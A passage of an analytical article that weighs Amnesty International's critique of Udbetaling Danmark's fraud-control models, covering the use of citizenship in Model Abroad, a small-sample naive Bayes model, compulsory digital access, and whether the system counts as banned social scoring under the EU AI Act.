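UDK replies that the check also measures attachment to Denmark, which counts for more than attachment abroad. A person can be selected only if they have weak or no attachment to Denmark and medium or strong attachment to another country. Citizenship has a low weight and can produce only a weak attachment by itself. The employment minister had given parliament a similar explanation in 2023. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet, American citizenship would add slightly to a person's measured attachment abroad.

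UDK's reply answers the suggestion that it investigates people merely for having a foreign passport, but does not show that citizenship makes no difference. Suppose medium attachment begins at 50 points, and a Danish pensioner and a foreign one each have 45 points because their travel, property and bank accounts are identical. If foreign citizenship adds 10 points, only the foreign citizen reaches medium attachment. The reply also refers to ties with any country outside Denmark, which does not explain the documented focus on non-EEA countries. Amnesty suggests that this focus may be because Denmark has agreements with EEA countries that make checks there easier.

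Amnesty goes too far when it writes that foreign ties "do not evidently correlate to fraud". UDK tested for such a correlation, and an official told Amnesty that foreign citizens move abroad after retirement somewhat more often than Danes do. The correlation could partly reflect whom UDK chose to investigate in the past, but Amnesty does not show that it is absent. Amnesty suggests using tax residence instead, but that may not help much with people who have hidden their departure from the authorities, since their tax records may still place them in Denmark.

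Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) says the pension check automatically excludes 98% of pensioners, leaving 2% whom staff may examine. It values the 36 decisions from 2023 at DKK 9.2 million, or about DKK 256,000 each. Sums this large are a good reason to check for undeclared departures, but they do not justify using citizenship in particular. UDK could rerun the model without citizenship and count how many of the successful cases it would miss. If it missed only one or two, the use of citizenship would be very hard to defend.

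The legal claim is also less straightforward than Amnesty suggests. The Race Equality Directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in a Danish case about the lender Jyske Finans that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. Amnesty has a stronger argument under the European Convention on Human Rights, under which states need very weighty reasons to treat people differently solely because of nationality. UDK would answer that citizenship is only one of several inputs. Prioritising people with non-EEA ties could still be indirect ethnic discrimination, but proving that would require evidence of its effects.

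### Is citizenship sensitive data?

UDK calls citizenship ordinary personal data. Amnesty International says it is sensitive because it can reveal ethnicity, and cites Article 4 of the GDPR, which contains the regulation's general definitions. The list of sensitive data is in Article 9. It includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin but does not mention citizenship.

Amnesty's position is still arguable, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a spouse's name that could disclose someone's sexual orientation. Citizenship is weaker evidence of ethnicity, since Danish and American citizens have many ethnic backgrounds, but it could reveal much more when combined with place of birth and family data. UDK says that the law allows the Joint Data Unit to use only non-sensitive data, so if a court classed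 citizenship as sensitive in this setting, UDK's own account of the law would undermine its legal basis for using it.

UDK's wording has made the dispute harder to follow. When an MP asked whether it used data on nationality, UDK took the word to mean "origin" and answered no, according to Beskæftigelsesministeriet. In the same answer, UDK confirmed that it used citizenship.

### Fictitious Employment and Unusual Sickness Absence

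The Fictitious Employment model looks for sham jobs that give someone a right to maternity benefits. It is a naïve Bayes classifier, which starts with the general odds of fraud and adjusts them for each trait in a case:

odds of fraud = starting odds × (share of fraud cases with trait 1 ÷ share of honest cases with trait 1) × (the same ratio for trait 2) × …

The method is called "naïve" because it assumes that the traits occur independently of each other among fraudulent cases and among honest ones. That assumption is doubtful here because a pay rise before leave and a high salary are likely to go together, so the model may count one piece of evidence twice.

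The training data are a bigger problem. According to Amnesty International, UDK trained the model on 25 known cases, all from 2016, although elsewhere Amnesty says roughly 30. If 3 of 25 fraud cases have a trait, the best estimate of its frequency among fraud cases is 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. If 5% of honest claimants have the same trait, the best estimate is that it multiplies the odds of fraud by 2.4, but the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.6, which would make fraud less likely, to 6.2. The model multiplies several such uncertain numbers together, and the documents Amnesty received contain no information on how well it performs.

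Amnesty worries that the model could target low earners if the authorities investigated them too often in the past. That is possible, but the known inputs suggest at least as strongly that it could target higher pay. Somebody who invented or inflated a job to get a larger benefit would be expected to have a pay rise shortly before leave or a job in a relative's company. Honest employees of family firms may therefore have more reason to worry than low earners in general. The small sample is a good objection whichever group it affects.

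The Unusual Sickness Absence model groups similar patterns of sick leave and picks out those that do not fit. People with rare or recurring illnesses might stand out, but UDK redacted so many of the inputs that Amnesty could not assess the risk.

### Compulsory digital access

Amnesty International separately accuses UDK of indirect discrimination through its online system. People apply for benefits through borger.dk, receive official messages in a digital mailbox and identify themselves with MitID, the national electronic ID. These requirements would exclude some people even if UDK stopped using fraud-control models.

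Some disabled people in the focus groups said they could not hold a phone or scan a code with it, and others had trouble remembering the steps for using MitID. Amnesty writes that MitID requires a smartphone, but one man with multiple sclerosis had a separate code reader. He could not see the six-digit number on it and needed someone to read it to him.

This help carries a risk of identity theft, because people have to share the login codes to their bank and medical records with assistants. Participants described having five or six assistants a week and around 50 over a lifetime. The assistants sign confidentiality agreements, and Amnesty does not report any actual identity theft. Still, a system that requires people to share this access is hard to call accessible. STAR did not respond to this point before publication.

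The evidence about women's shelters is weaker. In the survey, 28% of caseworkers said that women in their shelters lacked the technology to apply, which doesn't show how many women had that problem. The survey was also meant to find out whether women had been accused of maternity benefit fraud or refused benefits because of digitisation, but Amnesty's chapter on digital exclusion gives no results for either question. According to the chapter, 40% to 50% of women in the shelters are migrants, so barriers there may affect migrants particularly often.

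Amnesty cites studies estimating that between 15% and 23.8% of Danes aged 60 and over are digitally excluded, and a social worker who said that some older people depend on their adult children to apply. Danish law allows exemptions from digital post, as STAR notes, but Amnesty's interviewees say that authorities insist on digital communication anyway. Neither side gives the number of exemption requests that authorities refuse, which would help to resolve this disagreement.

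### Where others could test the results

Journalists in two other countries obtained the kind of evidence that Amnesty lacked. Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model and its training data, so it could test how changing a person's characteristics affected their risk score. The city had stopped using the model in 2021. In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on people whom the Social Insurance Agency had selected for checks on benefits for parents of sick children. They reported in November 2024 that the agency's model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency stopped using the model in 2025 while the Swedish data protection authority was investigating it. These findings make a similar disparity in Denmark plausible, but they cannot show which groups it would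 affect or how large it would be, because UDK's models use different inputs and methods.

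## Whether the system is banned social scoring, and what Denmark has done

The EU AI Act bans social scoring but allows high-risk systems that meet certain requirements. UDK must stop using its models now if they are social scoring, but may have until August 2030 to comply if they are high-risk. Amnesty's third charge, social scoring, could therefore have the largest consequences. Amnesty believes its evidence indicates that the ban should cover the models, and wants the system paused until there is enough evidence for a final assessment. UDK replies that its controls are not social scoring because they have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate, aim to ensure correct payments and comply with EU and Danish law.

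### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

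In February 2025, after Amnesty's report, the European Commission published guidance on the article, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the article differently. In October 2025 the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which supervises the ban in Denmark, published its own guide, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse*.

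UDK's models probably meet the first few conditions. An AI system has to infer how to produce its output, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025). That excludes software that only follows rules written by people, probably including simple register comparisons. The four models Amnesty examined use machine learning, so they are much more likely to qualify as AI systems.

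The algorithms also produce scores. According to the European Commission, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, which would cover Model Abroad's labels of weak, medium and strong ties. The Commission compares scoring with a German credit rating that the EU's Court of Justice examined in 2023. The rating grouped people with others like them to estimate how likely they were to repay a loan, and the court classed this as profiling. Estimating how likely someone is to commit benefit fraud is similar.

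The requirement about time excludes one-off assessments, such as a fictional case in the Danish guide where a landlord scores each applicant once and never updates the score. UDK's models meet this requirement because UDK reruns them every month, using data such as past cohabitation and entries and exits. The models also meet the condition about personal characteristics, which include income, address, family situation and household members. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen expects most AI systems that assess people to meet this second condition.

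### Whether an investigation is unfavourable treatment

UDK stresses that caseworkers, not algorithms, decide whether to stop a benefit. If only the loss of a benefit counted as unfavourable treatment, UDK could argue that the score was one of several factors in that decision.

The Commission's guidelines weaken this defence. They say that people receive unfavourable treatment when a score singles them out for extra fraud inspections, even if they suffer no particular harm. On that reading, a pensioner who has to send in a lease and bank statements because a model flagged her has been treated worse than people it did not flag.

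Human involvement doesn't exempt a system from the ban if the score plays a sufficiently important role in the final decision. The score plays a large role in the decision to investigate, because the model selects the case. Its role is smaller for people whose cases staff set aside without opening, and who may never notice anything. But the guidelines also cover systems that are capable of causing unfavourable treatment, so UDK cannot rely on those cases to argue that the ban doesn't apply.

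### Whether the data come from an unrelated context

Amnesty argues that UDK uses data for purposes unrelated to those for which authorities first collected it. This is true of much of the data, since the tax authority collects income data to assess tax and the motor vehicle register was not set up to find undeclared partners. But if a change of purpose were enough, the ban would cover almost any fraud model that uses public registers.

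The European Commission reads the ban more narrowly. It asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation, or whether their use leads to generalised surveillance. Its examples include several fraud checks, and the Danish guide adds a fictional one.

| Example | Data used | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Household allowance fraud (Commission) | Spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, internet connection, social media behaviour, performance at work | Yes |
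| Student housing grant fraud (Commission) | Internet connection, family status, education | Yes |
| Child benefit fraud, with families driven into debt (Commission) | Low income, dual nationality, social behaviour | Yes |
| Housing benefit fraud, with support refused (Danish guide) | Internet use, family relations, education | Yes |
| Benefit fraud in general (Commission) | Lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit | No |
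| Financial fraud by a company's customers (Commission) | Transactions, past history and other relevant data | No, if the consequences are justified and proportionate |

The same information can be relevant to one benefit and irrelevant to another. Family status is a suspicious input in the Commission's student housing example, but Really Single checks benefits that people receive because they have no partner, so marital status and past cohabitation are clearly relevant. The Danish guide describes the number of times someone has moved as irrelevant to a job centre deciding whether to offer support, but moves can help UDK establish who lives where.

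The guidelines are less helpful to UDK on Model Abroad. Travel, foreign property and foreign bank accounts are all obviously relevant to whether someone still lives in Denmark. Citizenship is less relevant, and nationality appears in two of the Commission's examples of banned fraud scoring. UDK says citizenship has a low weight, but the guidelines do not exempt low-weight inputs.

UDK's best answer would be that foreign citizens are somewhat more likely to move abroad after retirement. The guidelines do not specify whether such a correlation makes an input relevant. If correlation were always enough, the relevance test would exclude very little, since developers normally choose inputs that help predict something. The Commission treats having an internet connection as irrelevant, even though it might also correlate with fraud.

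The other two models are harder to classify. Contract length and pay before leave are relevant to whether a job is real, so the known inputs of the Fictitious Employment model look defensible. UDK redacted too much about the Unusual Sickness Absence model to allow a judgement. Investigators' use of social media is less relevant here because, by UDK's account, it comes only after the model has produced its score.

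Amnesty could also argue that checking millions of people every month amounts to generalised surveillance. The Commission does not seem to regard scale alone as decisive. In one of its examples, a tax authority runs a predictive tool on every tax return in the country. The Commission objects to using data on taxpayers' social habits and internet connections, but describes income, assets and data on family members as relevant.

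### Whether the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate

Even if all the data are relevant, the ban applies if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The Commission weighs how severely the treatment affects people against the behaviour and the aim of the check. Wrongly flagging someone does not automatically make the investigation disproportionate, because every risk-based check reaches some innocent people and the Commission does not consider all such checks illegal.

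Most of its examples involve much harsher treatment than a letter from UDK. In one, an agency removes children from their parents over minor matters such as missed doctors' appointments. In another, a municipality withdraws benefits from people it considers untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late. Recipients' rights to be heard and to appeal make a ban on this ground less likely, although the departure check is harder to defend because of its low hit rate.

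UDK's reply to Amnesty resembles an exception in the AI Act's preamble for lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise interprets the guidelines as permitting fraud detection that has a clearly defined purpose and follows EU or national law. But UDK cannot rely on this exception simply by stating that it complies with the law. If its use of citizenship proved unlawfully discriminatory, for example, Model Abroad would lose much of this protection.

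In an official inspection, UDK and ATP would have to show which data they use, why the data are relevant and why the treatment is justified. Amnesty asked for similar evidence and received no detailed answer. UDK may not have been obliged to give that evidence to an advocacy group, but the Danish supervisor can demand it.

The ban most likely covers some of the system's uses of data but not others. Really Single probably falls outside it, at least in its use of household data. Model Abroad is the most likely to be banned because it uses citizenship as an input, and UDK could greatly improve its position by removing that input. Amnesty's case against the system as a whole is weaker than its case against Model Abroad.

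Amnesty had also asked the Commission to state that the ban covers risk scoring with discriminatory outcomes, naming UDK's system as an example. The guidelines do not include that statement. Under them, social scoring may involve discrimination but does not have to. A model could therefore break equality law without being social scoring. According to a European Commission document, the Commission must also consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices, and has adopted its first report on this.

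### The high-risk rules and their dates

Amnesty says that if the models are not banned, they are high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. The annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The second group matters because UDK runs its models on people who already receive money. The Act's exemption for some preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people, which would matter if UDK argued that its models only prepare cases for human review.

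Amnesty wants Denmark to apply the high-risk rules early. These rules require providers to manage risks, examine their data for possible bias and keep technical documentation. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. These duties would address several of the gaps Amnesty found. For example, UDK said it keeps no records of its own tests and evaluations, which would be hard to reconcile with the documentation rules. The European Commission says meeting the high-risk requirements may help keep a system from becoming social scoring, which gives UDK a reason to comply early.

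Amnesty gives 2 August 2030 as the date when the high-risk provisions start to apply, which is the deadline for systems that public authorities already use. Slides from KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen* show that the general date for Annex III was originally 2 August 2026. A new UDK model would have had to comply from that date, as would an old one whose design changed significantly.

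The EU has since postponed the general date. Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) reported on the European Parliament's decision in June. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The 2030 deadline matters more for the models that Amnesty examined. The delay mainly gives UDK more time to introduce or redesign models before the new duties apply.

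The postponement does not affect the ban on social scoring, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to impose penalties for violating it since 2 August 2025. Denmark's opt-out from parts of EU justice policy exempts it from some of the Act's other bans, but not this one.

### Amnesty's demands and the Danish response

Amnesty's recommendations range from caseworker training to the residence requirement for child benefits. The table lists those most directly related to the models and their supervision.

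| Demand | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause the system until a final assessment of the ban is possible | No sign of a pause |
| Ban citizenship, nationality, foreign affiliation and their proxies from fraud risk scoring | No sign of such a ban |
| End the mass processing of residents' data for fraud control | Not met |
| Create an independent authority to oversee UDK, ATP and their use of AI | Partly met |
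| Add rules on automated decisions to the Public Administration Act | A separate bill on public-sector AI has been out for consultation |

UDK's board rejected the criticism. The Joint Data Unit kept supplying municipalities with control cases in 2025, according to KL's figures, so Denmark has not stopped using linked records to find wrong payments. Those cases do not prove that all four models are still running.

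Parliament set up Danish supervision of banned AI systems, as the AI Act required. The minister for digital affairs, Caroline Stage Olsen, introduced the bill in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* on 26 February 2025, and it became law in May. Section 2, as published by the official legal database Retsinformation, names Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Data Protection Authority and the Danish Court Administration as the supervisory authorities. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen is responsible for social scoring. The Data Protection Authority supervises only two of the other bans, on certain kinds of crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

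This meets part of Amnesty's demand for oversight, because a public body can now require UDK to explain how its models work and justify how it treats the people they flag. But Amnesty wanted an independent authority to monitor UDK and ATP specifically, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen has a much broader job. It also prepares legislation on how public authorities may use AI, which could make it a less detached supervisor of those authorities.

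Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), published in September, announced that the agency had finished its first inspection for banned AI practices. Computerworld's *Morgen-briefing* (2026) reported that the agency had found no unlawful practice. The agency had introduced the inspection as being about companies' use of AI, and telemarketing was one of the industries covered. There is no evidence that the inspection examined UDK, so its result does not show that the fraud-control models are lawful.

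### The 2026 bill on public-sector AI

Danish policy has meanwhile moved towards using more AI in public administration. In December 2025, the government of the time, KL and the Danish regions agreed to roll out three large AI projects from 2026. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Storskalaprojekter mv*, they focus on routine work, such as writing up conversations with citizens, and on helping people deal with the authorities. The ombudsman has asked the responsible ministry about the projects.

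A government taskforce studying how much public-sector work AI could free up by 2035 named unclear or outdated legal rules as a major obstacle, Kücüksu and Olsen write in the Danish journal *Politica*. They describe a draft bill, which Digitaliseringsstyrelsen presented in February 2026, as an attempt to deal with this problem. The bill covers the development and use of AI systems that process personal data in public administration, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New bill* (2026).

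From September to 12 October, the agency held a consultation on Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), a bill on the same subject. The bill starts from the taskforce's wish for clearer rules so that authorities could use AI more, while Amnesty wants rules that help recipients challenge decisions.

Such a law could also affect the argument over social scoring, because the Commission's guidelines are more favourable to scoring when national law specifies which data are relevant and ensures that the consequences are proportionate. A law that did this for each benefit would strengthen UDK's position considerably. General permission to use personal data in AI systems would help much less, because UDK would still have to explain why a pensioner's citizenship is relevant to whether she has left the country.
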